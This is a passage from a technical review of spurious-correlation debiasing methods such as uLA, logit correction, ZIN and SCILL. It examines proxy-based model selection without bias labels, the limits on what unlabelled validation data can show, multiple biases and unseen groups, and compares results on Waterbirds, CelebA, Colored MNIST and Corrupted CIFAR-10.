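Tsirigotis and colleagues repeat this for 64 random combinations of settings, or 128 on Waterbirds, and choose the combination with the highest score.

The values $\hat P(y,b)$ form a *soft confusion matrix*. An ordinary confusion matrix counts how often a classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. The soft version sums the predicted probabilities instead, so every entry is positive and has a finite logarithm. The proxy's uncertainty affects only the matrix. If the proxy gives an image a 70% probability of "waterbird" and 30% of "landbird", the image adds 0.7 to the "waterbird" column and 0.3 to the "landbird" column before any normalization, but its offset comes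 entirely from the "waterbird" column.

### Why the proxy stays fixed

Logit correction (LC), the method of Liu and colleagues, trains its proxy and its main network side by side, so the proxy's predictions keep changing. If LC used them to score the main network, the pseudo-groups would change from one epoch to the next. Let $S(f, b)$ be the score of network $f$ on the pseudo-groups of proxy $b$. The change in score over one epoch is then

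$$\big[S(f_{t+1}, b_t) - S(f_t, b_t)\big] + \big[S(f_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - S(f_{t+1}, b_t)\big]$$

Only the first bracket measures the main network's progress. The second can be large even if that network does not change. In the earlier example, the biased model A had a mean score of 81.1% with a good proxy and 94.7% with a poor one. If a proxy slowly memorised the training labels, A would seem to improve by more than 13 points without learning anything.

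Freezing the proxy makes the second bracket zero, so the scores of all checkpoints within one training run are comparable. Tsirigotis and colleagues give this comparability as a reason for training the proxy beforehand. Freezing the proxy also lets uLA estimate the confusion matrix only once, from the whole training set.

Such a criterion is still possible when the two networks train together. One could save every checkpoint, choose one version of the proxy afterwards and score all the checkpoints with it. But without bias labels, there is no obvious way to choose that version.

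### Shared errors

Tsirigotis and colleagues don't analyse how the loss and the criterion interact, but several consequences follow from the algorithm.

At $\eta = 1$, the loss trains toward the classifier that would be best if all pairs of class and proxy prediction were equally common. The mean score is the accuracy under those proportions. Training and selection therefore have the same target, which is group-balanced accuracy if the pseudo-groups match the true groups.

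If the proxy misses a bias, they miss it together. Suppose a dataset has two bias attributes. Each agrees with the class on 95% of the images, and within each class the two are independent. The proxy has learned only the first attribute. Now compare two networks that both ignore this attribute:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Second attribute agrees with the class | 93% | 88% |
| Second attribute conflicts with the class | 33% | 88% |
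| Every pseudo-group | 90% | 88% |

In each pseudo-group, 5% of the images have a conflicting second attribute, so P's accuracy is 0.95 × 93 + 0.05 × 33 = 90%. Both versions of the score select P, although it misclassifies two thirds of these conflicting images. The loss doesn't discourage this either, because the offset depends only on the proxy's prediction, which carries no information about the second attribute within a class.

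A selection criterion based on different information might conflict with the loss and so reveal a problem. Worst-class accuracy would not help if the classes were symmetric, but a second proxy trained under a different restriction might. XRM has the same weakness as uLA when it uses its discovered groups for both Group DRO and selection. EVaLS partly separates training from selection, because it picks training examples by their loss and uses another method to infer environments for selection. However, both steps start from the same ordinary network.

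uLA's two networks also start from the same pretrained features, so they probably find the same images hard. This makes it more likely that the proxy flags images that are merely difficult, which can mislead the criterion even when the proxy has found the right bias.

### A proxy that fits every training label

The interaction is easiest to see in the extreme case. Suppose there are two classes and the proxy predicts the correct class for every training image with a probability of 99.9%. Then $\hat b(x) = y$ throughout the training set, and

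$$\hat P(y \mid \hat b(x)) = 0.999, \qquad \hat P(k \mid \hat b(x)) = 0.001 \text{ for the other class } k$$

The offset now identifies the correct class on its own. If the main network's logits are equal, the adjusted model already assigns the correct class a probability of 99.9%, and at $\eta = 1$ the gradient is 500 times smaller than under ordinary cross-entropy. Even if the network's logit for the wrong class is five higher than for the correct one, the loss is only 0.14, compared with 5.01 without the offset. uLA leaves the offset out at prediction, so the network has to classify images without that help.

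What the network has learned by then depends partly on the optimiser. As long as the offset dominates, the loss with two classes is approximately

$$e^{-\eta m}\, e^{-d}, \qquad m = \log \frac{0.999}{0.001} = 6.9$$

where $d$ is the lead of the correct logit. The factor $e^{-\eta m}$ is the same for every image. With plain gradient descent it shrinks every update, so the network hardly learns. Tsirigotis and colleagues use a form of gradient descent on Waterbirds, but elsewhere they use AdamW, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. AdamW would largely cancel a common factor, unless the gradients became extremely small, and the network would then learn from the images in their original, biased proportions. In neither case would the adjustment remove any bias.

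If the proxy memorises only some training examples, those examples lose the adjustment. At $\eta = 1$ and equal logits, a waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training set has a gradient of 0.98 with a perfect proxy, but only about 0.15 if the proxy has memorised the image and predicts "waterbird". The network then learns least from the rare images that the proxy has memorised.

Training the proxy for too long harms the selection criterion less directly than the loss, because the proxy has not trained on the validation images. The mean score would reduce to class-balanced accuracy only if the proxy classified all of those images correctly. In practice it will misclassify some, including some bias-conflicting ones. Even if the proxy ruins the loss, it could therefore still misclassify enough bias-conflicting validation images for a biased main network to score badly, and selection would then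 reject that trial. This can help when the proxy has memorised bias-conflicting training images, but not when it never learned the bias, which is then missing from both the training and validation pseudo-groups.

### Tuning the proxy by its own score

The proxy is fixed within a trial but varies across trials, so uLA compares trials on different partitions of the validation set. On most datasets, the linear classifier trains alongside the self-supervised network, so the classifier's training length, which the search varies across trials, also determines which version of that network the main network starts from.

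How much the partition can distort a score follows from the simplified setting of models A and B. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy on bias-aligned images and $c$ its lower accuracy on bias-conflicting ones. With $r_1$ and $r_0$ again for the shares of bias-conflicting images among those that the proxy gets wrong and right, the two scores with two classes are

$$\text{mean} = a - (a - c)\,\frac{r_1 + r_0}{2}, \qquad \text{minimum} = a - (a - c)\,\max(r_1, r_0)$$

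A proxy that separates the groups badly can thus raise a network's score by an amount proportional to the network's own bias, $a - c$.

On Waterbirds, where half of each class in the validation set has the unusual background, the mean score hardly distinguishes between proxies in this simplified setting. A perfect proxy has $r_1 = 1$ and $r_0 = 0$, and one that guesses at random has 0.5 for both, so $r_1 + r_0 = 1$ in either case. But the minimum, which uLA uses on this dataset, is 75% with the perfect proxy and 85% with the random one for a network with $a = 95\%$ and $c = 75\%$. The trial with the random proxy would therefore score higher than a trial with the perfect proxy whose network reached 84% on the bias-conflicting images.

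Conversely, if a proxy is wrong mostly on images that are hard for every network, its trial receives a low score even if the main network is good. The formulas therefore show that trials are not strictly comparable, but they don't show which proxies the search will favour on real data.

Neither the paper's pseudocode nor the guide to its code describes a safeguard. In both, each run trains its own proxy, then uses it for the adjustment and for validation after each epoch. However, Tsirigotis and colleagues choose the self-supervised pretraining settings separately, by the validation accuracy of a linear classifier, so the proxy-based validation score does not influence those settings. They also vary the classifier's training length on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and conclude that a frozen, self-supervised backbone makes the result less sensitive to training length. If proxies trained for different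 lengths of time make nearly the same predictions, comparing trials that use them does little harm.

The 0.819 correlation between validation score and test accuracy, described in the previous section, is further evidence that the circularity was harmless on that dataset, if the trials there also varied the proxy. This is more doubtful for Waterbirds, where the proxy has no self-supervised backbone and the search varies the proxy's training length from 50 to 5,000 steps, or up to 67 epochs.

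A simple check would be to score every finished network with every proxy. For Waterbirds this takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores, all computable from stored predictions on 1,199 images. If the same few networks scored highest with most proxies, the choice of network would not depend on a lucky partition.

### What selection chose

Tsirigotis and colleagues list the settings with the highest validation score. The column for proxy training gives the length of the linear classifier's training, and the figures for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are for 1% bias-conflicting images:

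| Dataset | $\eta$ | Range searched for $\eta$ | $\tau$ | Range searched for $\tau$ | Proxy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 50 steps |
| CelebA | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 10 epochs |
| Colored MNIST | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 100 epochs |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 500 epochs |

Most of these values lie at the edge of the range searched. On Waterbirds, the selected settings were the strongest adjustment, the lowest temperature and the shortest proxy training available, with no weight decay. CelebA shows the same pattern. Better settings may lie outside these ranges. No search included a value of $\eta$ below 1.

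The searches were also sparse. On Waterbirds, 128 random draws cover less than 8% of the 1,680 possible combinations, and on average only about one of those draws combines $\eta = 3.0$, $\tau = 0.1$ and 50 steps. We therefore can't tell from the chosen trial which of these values mattered, or whether an untested combination with $\eta = 1$ would have done as well.

### Adjustment strengths above 1

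In theory, $\eta$ should be 1, because a larger value reverses the spurious correlation instead of removing it. But this assumes the frequencies are correct. A proxy's mistakes blur the confusion matrix and make the margins too small, which a larger $\eta$ can partly correct.

For example, suppose that the proxy for Waterbirds detects the background but makes a mistake on a random 10% of images in every group. Among the images that it assigns to land there would be about 3,167 landbirds and 156 waterbirds, instead of 3,498 and 56. The table compares the margins that follow from these counts with the correct ones:

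| Background according to the proxy | Correct margin | Estimated margin | $\eta$ that restores the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 4.13 | 3.01 | 1.37 |
| Water | 1.75 | 0.62 | 2.83 |

A modest error rate can therefore justify an $\eta$ close to 3 for one background. But the same $\eta$ applies to both backgrounds, and at $\eta = 3$ the margin for land would be 9.0, more than twice the correct margin. A larger $\eta$ also strengthens the offset on images that the proxy has assigned to the wrong background, and on those images the offset is in the wrong direction.

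The temperature $\tau$, which Tsirigotis and colleagues introduce to calibrate the proxy's probabilities, also affects the margins. At $\tau = 2$, the value they chose for Colored MNIST, a probability of 99% for one of ten digits falls to about 77% if the other nine digits share the rest equally. This flattens the matrix and reduces the margins, so the chosen $\eta$ of 1.5 may partly undo the effect of the chosen $\tau$.

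On Waterbirds the temperature has the opposite effect. At $\tau = 0.1$, a probability of 60% becomes 98%, so the matrix is close to one based on simple counts of the proxy's predictions. This sharpening makes sense for a classifier trained for only 50 steps, since its logits are probably still small. But low-confidence probabilities then can't explain the high $\eta$, so if blurred frequencies are the reason, the blurring must come from wrong predictions.

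Two things besides poor frequencies could explain the high adjustment strengths. Additive offsets lose their effect as a network's logits grow, so a larger offset may remain useful for longer during training. The selection criterion may also encourage strong adjustment, because on Waterbirds and CelebA uLA maximises the lowest pseudo-group accuracy, which a strong adjustment can raise at the expense of the others. The loss does not seem to require very high strengths on these datasets, since *Project-Probe-Aggregate* worked best with values close to 1, although that method trains only a linear classifier.

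### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The next table gives worst-group test accuracy from the comparison by Tsirigotis and colleagues. None of these methods has bias labels in training. The ranges are standard deviations, over five seeds for uLA:

| Method | Bias labels in selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC | Yes | 90.5 ± 1.1% | 88.1 ± 0.8% |
| ERM | Yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| JTT | Yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
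| MaskTune | No | 86.4 ± 1.9% | 78.0 ± 1.2% |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | No | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| uLA | No | 86.1 ± 1.5% | 86.5 ± 3.7% |

uLA's clearest success is on CelebA, where it is 8.5 points ahead of MaskTune and within two points of LC, which had bias labels for selection. Its standard deviation there is large, but the test set contains only 180 blond men, so 3.7 points correspond to about seven images.

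On Waterbirds, uLA matches MaskTune, which does not tune its settings on validation data. It is 4.4 points behind LC and slightly behind ordinary training that uses bias labels for model selection. The Waterbirds results therefore give little reason to prefer uLA's loss and criterion over simpler alternatives. uLA's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.5%, two points below Group DRO's, possibly because of the strong adjustment. On CelebA, its average accuracy is 93.9%, a point above Group DRO's.

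The standard deviations come from five training runs with the chosen settings, so they don't include the uncertainty from the search itself, which might choose different settings if repeated. Selection on Waterbirds used a sparse search with changing partitions, so the spread over repeated searches could well be larger than 1.5 points.

### Results on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10

Here Tsirigotis and colleagues report group-balanced accuracy for four shares of bias-conflicting training images. Group DRO had bias labels for training and selection, LC only for selection, and ERM and uLA for neither:

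| Dataset | Bias-conflicting | ERM | Group DRO | LC | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 63.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.1% | 68.8% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 33.4% | 34.6% | 34.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8% | 38.3% | 37.3% | 62.5% |
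| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 63.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 57.3% | 54.6% | 74.5% |

On Colored MNIST, uLA and LC are within four points of each other at every level. This is a good result for uLA on a dataset where class labels alone help little with model selection.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, uLA leads LC by 16 to 25 points at the three easier levels, but not at 0.5%. Doubling the number of bias-conflicting images from about 250 to 500 raises uLA's accuracy by 28 points, while doubling it again adds only 1.4. The proxy, the loss or the selection may fail at 0.5%, but the published settings cover only the 1% level, so we can't tell which.

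Results from a later method suggest that the data are not the obstacle. *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* (ICML 2026) treats spurious correlations as differences between the feature distributions of the classes. It also starts with a deliberately biased network, but trains it on only part of the training set, because networks trained on the full set overfitted and their features reflected the bias less. It then weights the examples so that the classes have similar distributions of these features. Its accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is 55.1% at the 0.5% level, 63.3% at 1% and 74.6% at 5%. This is more than 20 points above uLA at 0.5%, the hardest level, and close to uLA at the other two.

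### Separating pretraining from the loss

uLA's main network starts from features that it learned without labels, whereas LC's and Group DRO's results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 came without such pretraining. The large lead could therefore be due to pretraining alone. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this by training networks with and without self-supervised pretraining, using three losses: ordinary cross-entropy, uLA's loss, and logit adjustment with the true bias labels.

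On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and CelebA, pretraining did not greatly improve networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but it helped much more when combined with logit adjustment. A likely reason is that the pretrained features describe both the object and the corruption, and a network trained on biased labels still relies on the corruption unless the adjusted loss encourages it to use the object features.

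uLA's loss also came close to logit adjustment with true bias labels on these two datasets. This is the best evidence that the proxy's mistakes do little harm to training there. On sMPI3D the gap was large, and Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's gains on that dataset to pretraining.

For this experiment they used bias labels to select all the models. That keeps the comparison of losses fair, but the experiment therefore doesn't test the label-free criterion. The paper's tables don't show how much better uLA's networks would have done on the benchmarks if they had been selected with bias labels instead of the criterion. The tables also don't include ordinary fine-tuning with models selected by the criterion, which would show how much selection alone helps.

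A second experiment replaced MoCoV2+ with other self-supervised methods on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images. BYOL trains a network to predict the features of one altered version of an image from another, without comparing different images. Barlow Twins makes each feature agree across the two versions while keeping different features uncorrelated. All runs used $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 1$:

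| Pretraining | Group-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| MoCoV2+ | 62.5 ± 0.7% |
| BYOL | 59.7 ± 2.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 50.1 ± 1.2% |

Even the weakest version beats Group DRO by almost 12 points. Tsirigotis and colleagues consider BYOL within the margin of error of MoCoV2+, although with five runs each the gap is nearly three standard errors. They suggest that Barlow Twins does worse because features are correlated differently in the training and test data. Each pretraining method supplies both the proxy and the starting point, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two is worse.

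The reported set-up also has a small inconsistency. The MoCoV2+ result in the ablation is identical to the benchmark result, including its standard deviation, but the ablation specifies 1,000 epochs of pretraining and 100 for the linear classifier, while the benchmark settings give 500 for each.

### Sharing guessed groups in a later method

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) offers a more direct test of using one bias proxy for both training and selection. Its method, CoBalT, trains a network without labels to divide images into regions such as bird, tree or water, and sorts these regions into a small set of recurring concepts. It then trains a classifier on batches that balance the concepts and, where possible, the classes within each concept. It also uses each pair of class and concept as a group for validation.

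The researchers stopped training according to three different criteria: worst-group accuracy on human-labelled groups, worst-group accuracy on CoBalT's own groups, and average accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

| Stopping criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 90.6 ± 0.7% | 88.0 ± 2.5% | 79.0 ± 4.3% |
| CoBalT's groups | 89.0 ± 1.6% | 89.2 ± 1.2% | 73.5 ± 2.1% |
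| Average accuracy | 90.6 ± 0.7% | 81.1 ± 2.7% | 74.5 ± 2.0% |

Reusing the training groups for model selection can work well, but not reliably. On CelebA, stopping by these groups was eight points better than stopping by average accuracy, and as good as using human labels. On the other two datasets it gave no advantage, although the balanced validation set of Waterbirds favours average accuracy. On Colored MNIST, stopping by human-labelled groups scored more than five points higher than stopping by CoBalT's own groups, though with a large spread.

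The same comparison takes uLA's scores on Waterbirds (86.1%) and CelebA (86.5%) from the original paper, so it doesn't test uLA independently. Its 75.1% for uLA on Colored MNIST is not comparable with CoBalT's results. That figure is group-balanced accuracy on the ten-class version, but *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* reports it as worst-group accuracy on a version that combines the digits into five pairs.

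## What unlabelled validation data cannot settle

Most methods for guessing the bias assume that a network learns the spurious feature more easily than the intended one. Validation data with class labels but no bias labels cannot confirm this, because the same data can arise whichever feature is spurious. Nor can such data show how well a model performs on combinations of class and bias attribute that never occur in them. Collecting more data from the same source does not solve either problem.

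### Two explanations for the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the first problem with coloured digits. Each image has one of two shapes, one of two colours and one of two class labels. Shape matches the label in 75% of images and colour matches it in 85%. Within each class, shape and colour are independent. The images come from two equally large environments, such as two periods of data collection, but nobody recorded which environment each image came from.

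One explanation is that shape is the intended feature. Shape then matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Another explanation is that colour is the intended feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

| Features that match the label | Shape intended, environments 1 and 2 | Colour intended, environments 1 and 2 | Pooled data, either way |
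|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0%, 67.5% | 68.0%, 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15.0%, 7.5% | 12.0%, 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20.0%, 22.5% | 17.0%, 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5.0%, 2.5% | 3.0%, 4.5% | 3.75% |

Now suppose that one candidate model relies only on shape and another only on colour, and that the spurious feature matches the label in just 10% of test images. With unlimited validation data, the two models would score as follows:

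| | Shape model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| Average or worst-class accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Mean over pseudo-groups, colour-based proxy | 75% | 50% |
| Lowest pseudo-group accuracy, colour-based proxy | 75% | 0% |
| Test accuracy if shape is intended | 75% | 10% |
| Test accuracy if colour is intended | 10% | 85% |

Average accuracy always selects the colour model, and the pseudo-group scores always select the shape model. Each choice is right under one explanation and badly wrong under the other. No criterion computed from the pooled data can choose correctly in both cases, because the data are the same under both explanations.

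An image whose shape matches its label but whose colour does not is a valuable bias-conflicting example under the first explanation, but is mislabelled under the second. If the second is correct, a criterion that gives such images extra weight rewards models for reproducing labelling errors.

### The impossibility result

Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. They assume that a learner has only pooled inputs and labels, and that the intended features are the direct causes of the label. For any process that generates such data, they construct another that generates the same distribution but in which a feature that was spurious in the first process is a cause of the label.

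With one intended feature $x_v$ and one spurious feature $x_s$, the construction draws $x_s$ first, then the label given $x_s$, and finally $x_v$ given both:

$$p(x_s)\; p(y \mid x_s)\; p(x_v \mid x_s, y) = p(x_v, x_s, y)$$

By the chain rule of probability, the product is the original distribution. The data therefore fit both orders equally well.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't make the two explanations equally plausible. Anyone who knows birds would reject a process in which the background determines the species. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, as does the assumption that spurious features are easier to learn. Methods built on this assumption can work well where it is true.

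Selecting a model without bias labels always requires an assumption about which feature is spurious, and the unlabelled validation data cannot confirm that assumption. Bias labels identify the spurious feature and also make it possible to measure accuracy for each group. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) states that validation group labels are needed "to specify which biases to address".

### Tests on coloured digits

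Lin and colleagues built both versions of their example from MNIST digits. They compared ordinary training (ERM), Learning from Failure (LfF) and the environment inference method EIIL with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Only IRM had the true environment labels:

| Method | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
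|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test of XRM followed by Group DRO, and added two versions in which shape is the stronger feature:

| Version | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Intended feature | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 75% | 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
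| MCOLOR | 75% | 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| InverseCMNIST | 85% | 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| InverseMCOLOR | 85% | 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled training distribution, and their inverse versions also match each other. XRM beats ERM whenever shape is the intended feature and loses to it whenever colour is. Someone with only the pooled data from the inverse pair could not tell whether XRM would score 15 points above ERM or 35 below it.

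However, some of these scores are higher than should be possible with pooled data alone. Training on the same distribution should produce much the same model. If that model predicts the shared value when shape and colour agree, and follows shape in a fraction $q$ of the other images, its test accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65q$ on CMNIST and $0.85 - 0.75q$ on MCOLOR.

EIIL's 67.2% implies $q = 0.88$ and so 19% on the colour version, close to the 17.8% that Lin and colleagues measured. XRM's 71% implies about 15%, far below the reported 57%. Training or model selection may have used more than the pooled data, such as examples from the test distribution, so the four versions illustrate the argument well but do not test it cleanly.

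### Information from outside the pooled data

An extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as its time or place, can resolve the ambiguity. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to divide the data into environments. It looks for the division in which the classifier's features are least stable, while training the classifier to use features that stay stable. If $H(Y \mid X)$ is the loss of the best possible classifier given $X$, the method needs two conditions:

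$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

The first condition is that $Z$ adds no information about the label once the intended features $X_v$ are known. The second is that, for each spurious feature $X_s$, some division changes that feature's relation to the label. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the intended features if both conditions hold and fails if either does not.

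In one experiment, models were trained to recognise smiling in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute. ZIN was given annotations of other attributes, such as youth and glasses. Its worst accuracy across test environments rose from 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ERM, to 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. ZIN thus used seven other annotations in place of the gender labels, though in other settings the extra information requires no annotation. For classifying land cover from satellite data, coordinates raised accuracy on an unseen continent from 58.3% to 66.1%. Climate variables raised it only to 62.5%, apparently because they help predict land cover and so violate the first condition.

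A proxy's mistakes can also serve as environments, but whether they meet the first condition depends on which feature is intended, and that is unknown. Suppose a proxy relies only on colour in the digit example. If shape is intended, knowing whether the proxy is wrong adds no information about the label once shape is known. If colour is intended, colour and whether the proxy is wrong together determine the label, so the remaining uncertainty drops from 0.61 bits to zero. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that checking this condition requires knowing the intended feature.

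True environment labels are not always enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves for a simplified model that if the spurious features behave identically in every environment, the intended features cannot be identified from any amount of data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that IRM has the same requirement. IRM does not need the shortcut to be annotated or assume that it is easier to learn, but it does need environments in which the shortcut's link to the label varies.

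The selection criterion has to use that variation properly. When shape is the intended feature, the shape model is 75% accurate in both environments, while the colour model is 80% accurate in one and 90% in the other. Choosing the model with the highest worst-environment accuracy therefore still selects the colour model. The change in the colour model's accuracy suggests that it relies on the wrong feature, but stability alone is a poor criterion because a model that guesses at random is also stable.

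### What guessed groups must reveal

Even if the easier feature is spurious, the inferred groups may not expose all of it. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derive two necessary conditions for methods that look for a classifier stable across inferred groups. Their derivation assumes that spurious and intended features are independent within each class.

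*Falsity exposure* requires the groups to reveal every spurious correlation. If some function $h$ of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in all groups, it must carry no information about the label:

$$P(Y \mid h, g) = P(Y \mid h, g') \text{ for all groups } g, g' \;\Rightarrow\; P(Y \mid h) = P(Y)$$

Otherwise the best stable classifier will use $h$. *Label balance* requires the class proportions to be the same in every group. Without it, a classifier cannot be stable across the groups and also avoid using the spurious features.

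A split into majority and minority examples can fail the first condition when there are two biases. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images and a small patch matches it in 80%, independently within each class. EIIL then splits the images by whether colour, the stronger feature, matches the label. The patch matches the label in 80% of images in each group, so it looks as stable as the intended feature.

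Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with a colour bias and a patch bias, where the intended feature alone gives 75% accuracy. Their own method, SCILL, splits the data by a biased model's scores until those scores no longer differ much between the classes within a group. It then weights the examples to balance the classes. The table gives test accuracy with IRM as the training objective, by the data used to select the model:

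| Groups | Validation data with the training bias | Inferred groups | Data from the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority | 50.7% | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL, true spurious features | 61.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% |

Training with EIIL's groups produced much better models than the ones chosen by selection on those same groups. Knowing the true majority and minority did not help. With SCILL's groups, label-free selection was as good as selection on test-like data. The difference shows how much performance can be lost when the groups used for training and selection have the same flaws.

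Anyone can check label balance without bias labels. On MultiNLI, for instance, the ratio of two classes was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. But checking falsity exposure requires knowing the spurious features.

### Several biases at once

Research on simultaneous biases is still limited. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* considers only one bias at a time, though it acknowledges that several can be active. *MiMu* (2025) reports that networks rely on some shortcuts more than others, and on backgrounds more than on watermarks. A proxy would therefore probably find the stronger bias first and might miss the weaker one.

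UrbanCars, a dataset of composite car images, has two bias attributes, the background and a second object beside the car. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary linear classifier on frozen CLIP features for this dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.6% when groups were based on the background, 65.3% when based on the object and 38.7% when based on both. Using labels for only one bias would therefore overstate the classifier's worst-group accuracy by at least 26 points.

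Several debiasing methods use a language model to name likely biases and then remove the corresponding directions from the features. These methods lowered this classifier's worst-group accuracy to between 3.2% and 11.3%. When Mertia and colleagues supplied two of the methods with the true biases, worst-group accuracy was 17.7% and 21.0%, still below that of the classifier without debiasing. This is probably because the directions for the two biases overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other and may also damage useful features.

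Their alternative needs only class labels. Among pairs of images from different classes, 18.1% share at least one bias attribute, but 94.8% of the most similar pairs do. Their method learns a transformation that pushes these similar pairs apart, and they report a worst-group accuracy of 81.18%. They also report the same figure for the ordinary classifier's overall accuracy, so it needs checking. The method also assumes that images of different classes are similar because of the bias, which is another assumption about what is spurious.

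*BiasEdit* (2026) reports more success on a version of CelebA in which smiling is correlated with both gender and age. Its detection step identified both biases, and the method then outperformed the baseline. The difference may arise because gender and age are familiar attributes with common names, whereas the object in UrbanCars was added artificially.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains how removing one bias can make a model worse on some groups. The paper studies editing training images so that a suspected bias becomes random, for example by replacing backgrounds. In a simple linear model, each feature has a salience, the log-odds that it agrees with the label in training. The model classifies a group correctly if the intended feature and the remaining biases that agree with the label have greater total salience than the remaining biases that conflict with it.

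Suppose the saliences are 2 for the car, 2.5 for the background and 1 for the object. The group scores are then:

| Conflicting biases | No edits | Object randomised | Background randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Background | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Object | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Randomising only the object makes the model fail on cars with an unusual background and a typical object, because the object had been helping the model classify them correctly. Randomising the background is enough for the model to classify every group correctly. The lowest score never falls as edits cover more biases, so in this model worst-group accuracy cannot decline even when accuracy falls for individual groups.

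These edits bring in outside information, because someone or something has to judge whether they leave the label valid. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data, Alavi found that a single misjudged edit among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularisation made training less sensitive to such errors.

### Combinations that never occur

The number of groups doubles with each additional two-valued attribute. With two classes and 20 such attributes there are about two million groups, and any dataset is likely to be missing many of them. Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that methods based on reweighting tacitly assume that every group is present.

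Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by $p_{\text{test}}(y,z)/p_{\text{data}}(y,z)$ so that the weighted training average matches the test average. If a group has zero probability in training, this ratio is undefined and there are no examples to apply it to, so the weighted average leaves the group out, however large the sample is.

Selection has the same gap. If a share $s$ of all groups occurs in the validation data, then

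$$\text{group-balanced accuracy} = s\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{seen}} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{unseen}}$$

and validation can estimate only $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{seen}}$. With half the groups missing, a model that is 98% accurate on the rest could have a group-balanced accuracy anywhere between 49% and 99%.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of balancing the data when some attributes were absent from training. Balancing while training either the features or the classifier gave a worst-group accuracy 0.4 points below ERM on average, whereas balancing the classifier gained 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations. The comparison is a weak test because two of the datasets with absent attributes, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no attribute labels and equally large classes, so balancing the classes could change little. Some methods did beat ERM on individual datasets, for example by 33.1%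 to 27.7% on Living17.

sMPI3D isolates the problem better. It consists of photographs of a robotic arm holding an object in one of six shapes and six colours. The task is to recognise the shape, and colour is the bias attribute. Tsirigotis and colleagues let each shape appear in only $C$ colours in the 180,000 training and 18,000 validation images, but test on all 36 combinations. They repeat the experiment with five random choices of which combinations to include.

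At $C = 3$, where half the combinations are missing, ERM and logit correction had a group-balanced accuracy of 47.7% and 45.0%, as in the earlier comparison. The next table adds Group DRO, which had bias labels, JTT and uLA. Its last column assumes perfect accuracy on seen combinations, so it gives the lowest accuracy on unseen ones that is consistent with uLA's score:

| Colours per shape | Combinations seen | Group DRO | JTT | uLA | uLA on unseen combinations, at least |
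|---|---|---|---|---|---|
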